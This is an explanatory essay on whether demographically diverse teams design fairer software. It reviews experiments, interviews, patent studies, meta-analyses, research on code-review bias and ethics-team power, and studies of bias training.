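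Google, Meta and Microsoft have since stopped publishing such reports, according to Allwork.Space's *Google, Meta, And Microsoft Quietly End Diversity Reporting As DEI Pullback Widens* (2025). Microsoft told ESG Dive (2025) that it would show its progress through stories, insights and videos instead. The share of American companies that disclosed figures on their staff also fell, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DEI in Transition* (2025). Disclosure fell most for figures on women in management and women in the workforce as a whole.

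From 1966 until December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American laws against discrimination at work, required companies with at least 100 employees to report the sex and race of their staff by type of job. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) quotes the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, who argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate. At a hearing in August, most of the 22 speakers defended the reports. One of them, Donald Tomaskovic-Devey, who has used the data in dozens of research articles, warned of "flying blind into the future", according to *Researchers, advocates rail against government's efforts to end workforce data collection* (Savage and Olson, 2026). *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted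 2–1 on 8 December to end the requirement.

As You Sow's *Department of Labor Eliminates Reporting of Critical Workforce Composition Data* (2026), a statement by a shareholder group that campaigned for the reports, objects that companies reporting voluntarily can each pick their own categories and periods, or report nothing. Microsoft's videos are an example. But the old forms counted only sex and race, by broad job type across a whole company. They never recorded who worked on which software team, so anyone who wanted to link a team to its product already had to collect the data themselves. Researchers do lose a baseline for judging whether the engineers they study are typical.

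### Four ways a mixed team could help

A team member may know things about a group that colleagues would have to find out. For example, a developer whose surname is O already knows that one-letter surnames exist. But her knowledge is specific, and she may be as surprised as her colleagues by a customer who has only one name.

Members of a mixed team may also make different errors, as the men and women in Cowgill's experiment did, so their combined estimates may be more accurate.

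Diverse teams may also be more motivated to design fair software, since people may work harder to prevent a harm that could reach them or their family, even when their manager rewards only speed. Such a person would object to a feature that everyone on the team already knows is risky.

Finally, a mixed team may discuss its choices more carefully. Colleagues from different backgrounds have to spell out assumptions that people with a shared background can leave unspoken, which gives someone the chance to question them. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, mention this as a possible benefit of the communication barriers in diverse groups.

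The four routes predict different things:

| Route | Where a mixed team should do better | When the advantage should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of other lives | Decisions that affect a group with a member on the team | When the affected group has no member, or when user research supplies the same knowledge |
| Different errors | Estimates and predictions | When members settle on one answer before comparing their own |
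| Motivation | Choices about what to build, test or refuse | When a manager makes the choice, or rewards everyone for fairness |
| More careful discussion | Complex decisions of any kind, including those about absent groups | When members work alone |

Diversity could also make a team worse. Social identity theory, which describes how people favour groups they belong to, predicts less cooperation and more conflict between colleagues who see each other as outsiders. In a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) covering 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues found that demographically diverse teams showed more social categorisation, meaning that members sorted each other into "us" and "them". *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* lists conditions under which diversity may do more good than harm, such as a complex task, colleagues who treat each other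 as equals, and the absence of "fault lines". A fault line appears when several differences coincide, for example when all the women on a team are designers and all the men are engineers.

### An experiment with a loan system

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether diverse teams design fairer software. The researchers randomly paired 54 software engineering and computer science students. Each pair spent about an hour on a fictional project, an AI system that would help a bank assess credit risk and approve loans.

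The pairs received 24 user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of a feature someone wants, written from the user's point of view. Three reviewers had already sorted the stories into three groups. Eight promoted fairness, such as a customer's request that the software consider other evidence when someone has little credit history. Eight put fairness at risk, such as a loan officer's wish to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight were neutral, such as automatic checking of documents. Pairs gave each story a priority from 4 (high) to 1 (very low, or do not implement).

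The students filled in a private form only afterwards, giving their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability, neurodivergence and social background. The researchers then chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation. In 13 pairs at least one student was LGBTQ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or another sexual or gender minority), and in 14 both were heterosexual.

The paper gives the average number of stories per pair that received the "right" extreme rating and the average number that received a middle rating of 2 or 3. If every pair rated all eight stories, subtracting both averages from eight gives the average number that received the "wrong" extreme rating.

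| Average number of stories per pair | 13 pairs with an LGBTQ member | 14 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting, top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-promoting, middle ratings | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Fairness-promoting, rejected (by subtraction) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Fairness-risking, rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness-risking, middle ratings | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fairness-risking, top priority (by subtraction) | 1.46 | 1.42 |

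On average, pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected almost one more of the eight risky stories than other pairs did, but they gave top priority to fewer of the stories that would have made the system fairer. Magalhães and colleagues count both choices as "right" answers, and these pairs score 6.92 out of 16, compared with 6.50 for the others.

Whether that means a fairer loan system depends on what the bank does with the middle ratings. If it builds only top-priority features, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs would give it about as many risky features as the other pairs and, on average, half a fair feature fewer. If it eventually builds everything that a pair did not reject, both groups would give it about 7.2 fair features, but the LGBTQ-diverse pairs would let through 2.8 risky ones and the other pairs 3.7. The advantage therefore comes entirely from risky features that the other pairs were unsure about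 and left on the list.

Magalhães and colleagues also report an error score, the number of fair stories rejected plus the number of risky stories given top priority. They put it at 2.15 for LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 2.29 for the others, and conclude that diverse pairs made fewer mistakes. Calculating the score by subtraction from the figures in their table gives 2.23 and 2.21, which are nearly equal. The published averages amount to 28 errors among the diverse pairs and 32 among the others, while the recalculated averages amount to 29 and 31. A story left blank could explain why the published count is lower for the diverse pairs, but not why it is higher for the others.

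The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, although they describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant". The 27 pairs together rejected 59% of the risky stories. If every pair had had a 59% chance of rejecting each one, a rough calculation suggests that two groups of this size would still differ by at least as much as these did about 8% of the time. A similar calculation for the combined score gives a gap at least as large as the observed one more than half the time. An experiment would need roughly 300 pairs in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.42 on that score.

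Random pairing prevented friends from working together, but the researchers could not randomly assign sexual orientation. LGBTQ students may have differed from the rest in gender, politics or interest in fairness, and any of these could explain the result. Magalhães and colleagues report that they chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after the sessions because it split them into groups of similar size. That reason is sensible, but a comparison planned in advance would be stronger evidence. The grouping also measures whether a pair included an LGBTQ student more than how much its members differed. A pair of two LGBTQ students would count as diverse, while a heterosexual pair of a Black woman and a white man would not.

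The paper describes LGBTQ-diverse pairs as careful and thoughtful when they gave fair stories middle ratings, but it treats other pairs' middle ratings of risky stories as a weaker stance against harm. A simpler explanation for both results is that LGBTQ-diverse pairs tended to give lower ratings overall, which would produce both fewer top ratings for fair stories and more rejections of risky ones. Their ratings of the eight neutral stories could have tested this, but the results table leaves them out.

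Pairs also explained their choices in writing. Only those with an LGBTQ member mentioned inclusion, though both groups wrote about discrimination and ethics. One heterosexual pair chose "what maximizes profit", and one LGBTQ-diverse pair wanted to cut the bank's risks and increase its profit. Four of the 14 heterosexual pairs preferred not to comment on how they had worked together, so this part of the comparison rests on even less data.

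The experiment does not support the claim in the paper's title. In one group of students, pairs with an LGBTQ member were more willing to reject risky features. This fits the motivation route and is a specific finding that a larger study could test. The experiment cannot show whether discussion contributed to this result, because no student rated the stories individually.

### What practitioners remember

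De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked professionals about the same question. The 25 participants worked for one software company in Brazil and Portugal, on four AI projects: a sign-language translator, models for an oil and gas company, a language model for education and facial recognition for a cosmetics firm. The researchers grouped what they heard into six roles that diversity played:

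- People with different experiences noticed different biases.
- Working with colleagues from marginalised groups made developers more empathetic towards users.
- Mixed teams recognised discrimination that others might treat as a rare exception.
- They asked more often whose needs a decision served.
- They combined kinds of expertise when a bias had several causes.
- They acted as a standing safeguard, because everyone shared responsibility for questioning assumptions.

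The useful evidence comes from particular cases. On the sign-language project, one participant said a deaf colleague "completely changed the way we worked", and another described how the team reconsidered the interaction design. Another team revised its dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, and other visible conditions. One participant said that planning to include people with reduced mobility in the team had led to a fairer training set. Each case closely fits the knowledge route, since the colleague knew about the people the product had to serve.

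Such accounts show that a colleague's experience sometimes changes a product, and how. They don't show how often this happens, or whether the team would have found the problem anyway when it tested the translator with deaf users. There was no comparison with less diverse teams. People also easily remember when a colleague spotted a problem, but they can't remember biases that a diverse team never noticed.

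The interviews were not anonymous and the questions concerned how diversity helps to identify and reduce bias, which made favourable answers likely. No participant described conflict or any other drawback, though other research on mixed teams regularly finds them. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially acceptable answers. A smaller problem is that they report interviews of 23 to 42 minutes but less than five hours of recordings in total, when 22 interviews of even the minimum length would have taken more than eight hours.

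This study is also not fully independent of the other evidence. Two of its three authors worked on the loan experiment. Its 25 participants and four projects match those in the study of "bias smells", which also linked homogeneous teams to unfairness. If the two papers draw on the same interviews, their agreement is not additional evidence.

### Who invents for women

Medicine offers stronger evidence that the makers' identity affects what they make. In *Who do we invent for?*, Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) examined American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Koning explained in The Conversation that they used National Library of Medicine software to classify the opening text of 441,504 patents by subject, including whether it concerned women or men. All-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health.

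The 35% is a relative figure. If 12% of the patents by all-male teams concerned women's health, about 16% of those by all-female teams would, so most inventions by women would still focus on something else. The total effect was still large because few women held patents. Teams with at least as many women as men produced 6.3% of patents in 1976 and only 16.2% in 2010. Koning and colleagues estimate that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions for women over the period, an increase of 12%.

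Part of the gap arises because women are more likely to work in fields such as gynaecology, where any inventor would focus on women. But the pattern also held within narrow areas of invention, according to IESE's *Patently underrepresented* (2021), a summary from the business school where Samila works. Among inventors working on atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, women were still more likely to aim at women's needs. The researchers could not randomly assign inventors to diseases, so women who chose a field may have differed from the men in it in other ways. Still, the evidence comes from real inventions over 35 years, and the inventors did not know that anyone would study their work.

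The results fit the knowledge and motivation routes and offer little support for the idea that mixing men and women itself helps. *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021) reports that mostly female teams were 18% more likely to hold patents that would help women, about half the figure for all-female teams. If careful discussion between men and women produced the effect, mixed teams should have focused most on women's health, and all-female teams should have looked more like all-male ones.

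Applied to software, these findings bear more on which products exist than on whether a given product treats people fairly. They make it more plausible that Apple's Health app would have tracked periods from the start if more women had chosen its features. They are much weaker evidence on whether a loan system designed by women would approve women and men on equal terms, since an inventor can set out to help women and succeed without comparing anything across groups. Koning also observed that women were more likely to test whether an invention affected men and women differently, for example whether a drug had worse side effects in women. This comes closer to fairness, and a software team with the same habit would produce the per-group reports that the shop's manager never asked for.

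### Diversity and performance in general

Far more research exists on whether diverse teams perform better than on whether they design fairer software. Wallrich and colleagues searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports published between 1961 and 2023. They measured each link between diversity and performance as a correlation, and decided in advance to treat any below 0.1 as too small to matter.

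| Kind of diversity | Examples | Average correlation with team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity, nationality | 0.014 |
| Cognitive | Education, values, personality | 0.020 |
| Job-related | Role in the organisation, years of service | 0.042 |

All three averages are positive and far below the threshold. If diversity and performance both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.014 would mean that a team with above-average demographic diversity had about a 50.4% chance of performing above average. That correlation may be slightly too high, because significant negative results for demographic diversity seem to have been published less often than positive ones.

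Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of true correlations between demographic diversity and performance lie between about −0.18 and 0.21, so diversity goes with clearly better performance in some settings and clearly worse in others. They could explain little of this variation. The link between diversity and performance was somewhat stronger for research and development teams (0.058) and for creative outcomes (0.056), which resemble software design more than assembly-line work does, but it stayed below the threshold. Creative work did not strengthen the link for demographic diversity. They could not test whether a team's attitude to diversity makes a difference, because too few studies had recorded it.

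Companies often justify diversity by its effect on profit. As You Sow reports that, among 1,482 listed companies, those with more diverse management tended to have higher income, faster growth and better returns. Wallrich and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.011 between diversity and companies' financial results, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither result shows cause and effect. Successful companies may, for example, find it easier to recruit widely.

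None of these outcomes measures fairness, so the meta-analysis cannot refute the claim that diverse teams design fairer software. The team behind the shop's new checkout page would count as high-performing regardless of how the page affected older customers. The meta-analysis also excluded pairs and most student groups, so the loan experiment would not have qualified for inclusion.

It does bear on the proposed routes, though. If mixing people generally made discussion more careful or cancelled out many errors, diverse teams should have performed noticeably better across all sorts of work. The tiny average suggests that these general benefits are small or that friction between colleagues cancels them. This objection doesn't apply to knowledge and motivation, because they predict gains for particular groups of users, which ordinary performance measures seldom capture.

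### Could testing do the job instead?

Critics can argue that a company which wants fair software should test it on the people who will use it, regardless of who wrote it, because no team can contain a member of every group. If a team of eight were a random sample of users, the chance that it included someone from a group that makes up 1% of users would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. For a group that makes up 10% of users, the chance would be 57%. A random panel of 300 testers would have a 95% chance of including someone from the 1% group. Real teams are not random samples of their users, so the odds are even lower for groups that are rarer among developers than among users.

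One colleague also cannot measure an error rate. Suppose a young engineer from Ghana tested the face recognition algorithm from Grother's talk by comparing his photograph with those of 100 other young Ghanaian men. He would have only about a 6% chance of seeing any false matches, even though the algorithm made such errors about 15 times as often for Ghanaians as for Poles. Obermeyer's team likewise needed the records of nearly 50,000 patients to expose the bias in the hospital software.

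Testing is also much quicker to change than staffing. Google took four years to raise the share of Black people in its leadership by 2.5 percentage points, while a company can usually recruit a panel of testers in weeks.

But somebody has to decide whom to test and what to compare. A colleague's knowledge improves testing when it adds a test case, such as an adult passenger with the title "Miss". One professional whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed thought that even structured ethics reviews risk becoming superficial when the reviewers are all alike.

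Tests also examine only what a team has built. The first version of Apple's Health app could have passed every test of the data it recorded and still had nowhere to enter a period. Tests would also miss a feature that a team dropped from the plan before anyone wrote code. The case for diverse teams is strongest at this early stage, where the patents show an effect and there is nothing yet to test. Testing is clearly better for measuring error rates in a finished product.

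None of these studies directly compared having a mixed team with using a varied panel of testers. An experiment could give such a panel to only some of the mixed teams and only some of the uniform teams, then count each product's errors for every group of users. If uniform teams with a panel did as well as mixed teams with one, the main benefit of a mixed team would be knowledge that a company can also get from its users.

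### The cost to minority staff

When a company relies on diverse teams to make its software fair, it can create extra work for the people that fairness is meant to help. Suppose that a company of 1,000 people has the same share of Black employees as Google, 5.7%, and wants a Black member in each of its 125 teams of eight. Its 57 Black employees would have to cover more than two teams each on average, while their white colleagues worked on one. If the extra work doesn't count towards promotion, it makes their careers harder.

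It also asks one person to speak for a whole group. A gay engineer may know nothing about how lenders treat gay couples, and may not want colleagues to treat him as the expert. In the interviews, the sixth role of diversity was supposed to guard against this, because participants described responsibility for bias as shared by the whole team. But they also credited particular colleagues with the discoveries, and the researchers did not ask how much time this took or whether anyone resented it.

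Magalhães and colleagues collected the students' sexual orientation only after the task, because they thought it unethical and impractical to expect people to disclose it on request. A manager who wanted to act on their result would face the same problem, and employees would not have the anonymity that the students had. Choosing people for a project because of their orientation or race would also be direct discrimination, even if the intention were good.

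The deaf colleague's experience was central to the sign-language project, so it belonged in the job from the start. A team that needs such knowledge only occasionally may do better to pay outside users or specialists for it, and leave its minority members free to do the work they were hired for. Any colleague can then read the results and argue for a change, though the change still depends on whether the rest of the team listens.

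## Who gets heard inside a team

The deaf colleague on the Brazilian sign-language project improved the translator because the rest of the team acted on what they learned from that colleague. Many people with equally useful knowledge never influence a design. Someone has to notice that a design will fail a group of users and say so, colleagues have to take the warning seriously, and somebody with enough authority has to change the plan.

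A team can lose most of its warnings even if it does fairly well at each of these points. As an invented example, suppose a team notices half of the faults that would harm a certain group, and 70% of its warnings make it through each of the three later points. The team then fixes 0.5 × 0.7³, or about 17%, of the faults. If new members with relevant experience raise the share it notices to 90%, it fixes 31%. If instead nobody joins but 90% of warnings make it through each later point, it fixes 36%. The research mostly covers one point at a time.

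### Noticing

Developers may not recognise that a choice could harm someone. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, reports that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. The developer of the name form probably wouldn't have considered a two-character minimum an ethical decision.

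Distance from users makes problems harder to notice. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics*, surveyed 217 software workers, mostly in Africa, Western Europe and North America. Only about a third said it was always clear how their code would affect users, and 37% said their employer rarely or never considered whether a new feature might affect demographic groups differently. Still, 57% thought their employer's software raised ethical issues, though the examples they described most often concerned privacy rather than unfairness.

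Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide*, asked 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley about the social effects of their work. At small start-ups, 38% believed their product was harming society overall, compared with 11% at large companies. Large companies may do less harm, or their staff may see too little of the product to judge it, or may be more careful about what they admit. The start-up figure comes from only about 60 people.

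### Speaking up

Some people keep quiet to stay in line with a group. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer about a third of the time, but far less often when one other person answered correctly. They risked only embarrassment, whereas a developer who contradicts a team may also risk losing their job. The review by Mohanani's team showed that researchers have hardly studied conformity among developers.

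Interviews are a better source on why people stay silent. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. Many needed the income. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers in the United States on an H-1B visa who lose their job must quickly find another or leave the country. Some respondents blamed hostile managers, but others found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. One man found it easier to object when he worked remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

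A manager can easily mistake silence for agreement. One engineer who had to build a way around spam filters deliberately built it badly, and another only pretended to finish a task. Neither objected openly, so neither gave the manager a reason to reconsider.

The participants in this study volunteered because they had experienced ethical concerns, so their answers cannot show how common silence is. Olson and colleagues' survey suggests that it may be less common than these stories imply. Of the 122 people who reported ethical issues at work and answered a question about speaking up, 23 (19%) said they rarely or never shared their views with senior colleagues. But respondents may have overstated how often they speak up, since it is easier to claim this in an anonymous survey than to do it.

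Some concerns never come up because the team considers them off topic. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) had three corporate teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, play a card game about what could go wrong with AI products. A player might combine "autonomous food delivery" with "blind user". The researchers then asked most of the players how the game compared with their usual discussions. Ideas about what was in "scope" and differences in power within the group affected what people felt free to criticise at work. The game broadened the conversation but was unlikely to change any product. It was more likely to help people find colleagues who shared their worries, and in Asch's experiments a single ally made dissent much easier.

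*A Multifaceted View on Discrimination in Software Development Careers* (2025) found that some developers change their behaviour to avoid discrimination, although many members of the groups concerned reported no personal experience of it.

### Being believed

Colleagues judge a warning partly by who gives it. Researchers can use code review to measure whether they judge code in a similar way, because another engineer must approve each change before it becomes part of the product. A developer who wanted to fix the name form would need this approval for her change.

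*The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill et al., 2022) analysed more than two million code reviews at Google from the first half of 2019. It flagged a review as "pushback" if a reviewer seemed to be causing unnecessary conflict while blocking a change. Such reviews typically took more than nine rounds, 48 minutes of the reviewer's time and 112 minutes of the code author's. The model allowed for the size of the change, the number of reviewers, and the code author's seniority and time at the company.

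The results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column of the table shows what each would mean, assuming the comparison group had a 5% chance of pushback.

| Author of the code | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Chance of pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.21 | 6.0% |
| Black engineers | White engineers | 1.54 | 7.5% |
| Asian engineers | White engineers | 1.42 | 7.0% |
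| Latino engineers | White engineers | 1.15 | 5.7% |
| Aged 60 or over | Aged 18 to 24 | More than 3 | More than 13% |

Most individual reviews would go the same way whoever wrote the code, but small differences add up. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that women and ethnic-minority engineers at Google spent a total of 1,050 hours a day on extra rounds of review, about 4% of all the time engineers spent responding to reviewers.

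Factors other than reviewers' prejudice could also explain the pushback. Murphy-Hill and colleagues had expected Asian engineers to face less of it than white engineers, because stereotypes portray Asians as good at engineering, but Asian engineers had higher odds of facing it. The researchers suggest that engineers who speak English as a second language may need longer to explain their code, which has little to do with stereotypes about talent. They also could not measure the quality of the code, and their flag for pushback catches many reviews whose authors felt no conflict.

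On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a public project. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) examined about three million proposals and identified the contributors' gender from their profiles on the social network Google+. Projects accepted 78.7% of women's proposals and 74.6% of men's. One explanation is that the women were more skilled on average, because less confident or less able women had already left programming.

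The researchers then looked at outsiders, people who did not belong to the project. Women's acceptance rate was 12.0% lower when their profile revealed their gender than when it didn't, while men's was 3.8% lower. But people who hide their gender may differ in other ways from people who show it. When the researchers compared similar proposals, men and women with neutral profiles did about equally well, and men did 1.2% better when gender was visible, a gap of roughly one proposal in a hundred. The researchers found little sign of bias among insiders. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite later research on GitHub-style projects in which white developers' contributions were more likely to be accepted than those of other developers.

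At Google, by contrast, women met more pushback even from their own teammates. The two results may be compatible, because the GitHub study counted acceptances and the Google study measured effort. A woman's change can be accepted after extra rounds of argument.

Harsh reviews may also discourage people from trying again. In *Destructive Criticism in Code Review*, Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the developers they surveyed had received inconsiderate negative feedback in the past year. Women were less motivated than men to keep working with someone who had criticised them destructively.

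*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) tested an obvious remedy, hiding the author's name, in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers. Reviewers could often guess who had written the code. On a small team, where everyone knows who is working on what, anonymity probably protects nobody. It is even less useful for a warning based on personal experience, since a deaf engineer can hardly explain how deaf people use a translator without revealing that she is deaf.

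Colleagues may also doubt the kind of evidence a person offers. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that tools that document ethics in numbers push lived experience aside as a legitimate source of knowledge. It is reasonable to ask for numbers when measuring error rates, but one woman asking where to record her period would have been enough to show that Apple's Health app had no place for it.

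None of this research observed how colleagues react to warnings about unfair designs. Some engineers have to work harder to get their code approved in review, and it is plausible but unproven that they also have to work harder to get a warning accepted.

### Changing the plan

Coworkers may agree with a warning and still do nothing about it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues found that an engineer's chance of getting a concern addressed depended on how much of the company's business it called into question.

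| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A missing feature | Virtual-reality software without options such as one-handed use | Her colleagues told her that "nobody asked for it" |
| A planned feature | Rounded map coordinates that would wrongly deny people insurance | The client dismissed the objection, and the engineer resigned |
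| A whole product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left and believed the project could not continue without him |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting |

The insurance engineer, who had once lost belongings in a flood, noticed the problem and explained it to the client. He suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties on the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. Training in how to recognise unfairness would not have helped, because he had already recognised it.

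Some engineers had more success by presenting an ethical concern as a business problem. One engineer worried that a system for identifying strangers' faces would help surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they switched to a system that checked whether two pictures showed the same person. This tactic works only if the fair choice is also cheaper or more profitable.

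Some companies employ staff to promote ethics, but these staff often lack the authority to insist on it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current and former members of ethics teams. Product managers usually welcomed the ethics staff but then said there was no time before launch. Some product teams asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

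Managers rewarded progress on growth and revenue, so ethics staff had to prove in those terms that fairness was worth a delay. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. When ethics staff recommended tools that compare a model's performance across groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer.

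The interviews may understate how isolated these teams were. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Ethics staff can't influence managers who don't know they exist, though this sample is far too small to estimate how common the problem is.

People who push harder take a personal risk. One man who had started his company's ethics work left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if something went wrong, and he had no protection. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. If they are right, speaking up is riskiest for the people a company most needs to hear from.

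Olson and colleagues' survey seems to contradict this. Among respondents who reported ethical issues, women were more likely than men to feel that their opinions were valued, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their feedback influenced the product. But the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the survey can't separate the effects of gender, race and country. Black engineers in Nairobi or Lagos usually have Black teammates, so the survey provides little evidence about how much influence they would have as the only Black person on a team.

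About a quarter of the respondents who had reported issues said they could rarely or never intervene. Of the 22 respondents whose employer put release dates first, 14 said this interfered with the team's attention to ethical issues.

Executives have the most influence over a plan. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, 81% of developers said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. Conservative developers were nearly as likely to say so as liberal ones. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports from the same survey that 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a surveillance tool. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. The 74% were predicting their own behavior, but few of them seem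 likely to block a plan by refusing to work on it.

### The objection from power

Critics of research on cognitive bias can use these findings to argue that this research blames individuals for what organisations do. The insurance engineer, who was not biased, lost the argument because the client paid the bills and the manager controlled his job. Widder, Zhen and colleagues warn that tools for spotting ethical problems can support the convenient view that unimaginative engineers are the problem and training is the solution. A company that accepts this view can train its engineers without changing its goals, deadlines or promotion rules.

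West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argue in *Discriminating Systems*, a report from the AI Now Institute, that companies cannot deal with bias in their systems without dealing with the lack of diversity in their workforce, and vice versa. In their view, the makers' prejudices and the data's flaws both come from who holds power.

The objection also applies to fixes that work technically. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses the common remedy of collecting more data about underrepresented groups. It quotes the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who asks what it means to become "more accurately identifiable" in an unjust society. If engineers made face recognition equally accurate for everyone, fewer innocent Black people would come up as false matches. But police could still search for Black suspects more often than white ones, and better engineering judgement would not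 change that.

### Why judgement still matters

Organisations act through people, and people with the same incentives sometimes decide differently. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that the developer usually has the greatest influence once a task reaches the coding stage. Nobody's profits depended on a form rejecting the surname O. Managers may never learn of choices like this, so a developer with better judgement could have fixed the form without asking permission.

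Blaming the organisation can also become an excuse. *Excuses, Excuses*, an article on the moral agency of AI developers, discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that each can deny responsibility for it. Its review of earlier studies found that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but their workplaces often make it hard to act on that feeling. Giving developers more power would not automatically give users more of a voice, because AI developers' values differ significantly from the general public's, as Selling and Strimling (2026) report in *Shaping AI from within*.

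Power can also distort judgement. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, or he may have sincerely believed what he said because people below him in the hierarchy had no reason to bring him bad news.

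### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts imply different remedies. If poor judgement causes most unfair designs, companies should invest in training, contact with users, and procedures that require people to voice disagreement. If power causes them, companies or governments should give someone the right to stop a launch, protect people who object, and change what managers earn bonuses for.

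The known cases support both explanations. The airline's programmers would presumably have corrected the rule about "Miss" as soon as they learned that British women use the title, so ignorance explains that fault well. The British police chiefs knew about the errors in their facial recognition system and accepted them to keep the leads, which favours the explanation from power. Cases become public for many reasons, though, so counting them would not show which kind is more common.

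In the patent research, all-female teams more often invented things for women, and inventors have a good deal of control over what they invent. If power matters most, a mixed software team should have a similar effect only when its members can choose the features. Researchers could test this by comparing mixed teams that set their own priorities with mixed teams that get a fixed list from a manager.

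A large company could also run a more direct experiment by randomly dividing its product teams into four groups before their next launch. One group would receive a report on how the product works for different users, another would get a reviewer with the authority to delay the launch, a third would get both, and the fourth would carry on as usual. The researchers would then compare how many products from each group launched with a serious fault for some category of users.

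If managers mostly act in ignorance, the report alone should prevent nearly as many faults as the report and the reviewer together. If they mostly act under pressure, faults should fall substantially only in teams that have both. Testing the reviewer alone would tell us little, because a reviewer with the power to stop a launch still has to know what is wrong with the product.

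## What bias training changes

Companies can arrange a training course more easily than they can appoint a reviewer with the power to delay a launch. American companies spend about $8 billion a year on diversity training alone, according to *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of workplace studies. Whether training makes software fairer depends partly on what the trainers try to change. Diversity and implicit-bias training deals with beliefs and automatic associations about social groups. Debiasing training here means only training that deals with errors such as anchoring and confirmation bias. Ethics or fairness teaching shows engineers how software can harm people and how to measure unfairness.

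| Training | What participants do | What researchers measure | When they measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and implicit bias | Learn about stereotypes, often take an IAT, practise responses to workplace scenarios | Test scores and attitudes, occasionally conduct at work | Usually in the same session, rarely weeks or months later |
| Cognitive debiasing | Watch a video or play a game about common errors of judgement | Answers to test problems, occasionally a realistic decision | Immediately and up to about three months later |
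| Ethics and fairness for engineers | Look for unfairness in real datasets and try to reduce it | Student projects and opinions | At the end of the course |

### Changing a score on an implicit test

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Each study tried to shift scores on the IAT or a similar test, and nearly two-thirds concerned relations between social groups. Procedures that directly weakened an association lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and those that gave participants a goal, such as avoiding bias, lowered them by 0.29. After a shift of 0.23, the average participant has a less biased score than about 59% of people who did not take part.

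Procedures that lowered test scores barely changed behaviour. Those that directly weakened an association shifted behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, and the others had no clear effect on it. Six procedures that made people feel threatened made behaviour moderately more biased but left test scores almost unchanged. In the 63 studies with enough data to check, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that a change in score caused a change in behaviour.

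Most of these experiments were too short to provide much evidence about a training programme. Only 3% of the samples went through more than one session, and fewer than 7% took a test again after a delay. More than 80% consisted entirely of university students. Forscher and colleagues also cite a series of studies in which nine procedures lowered scores immediately but had little or no effect a few days later.

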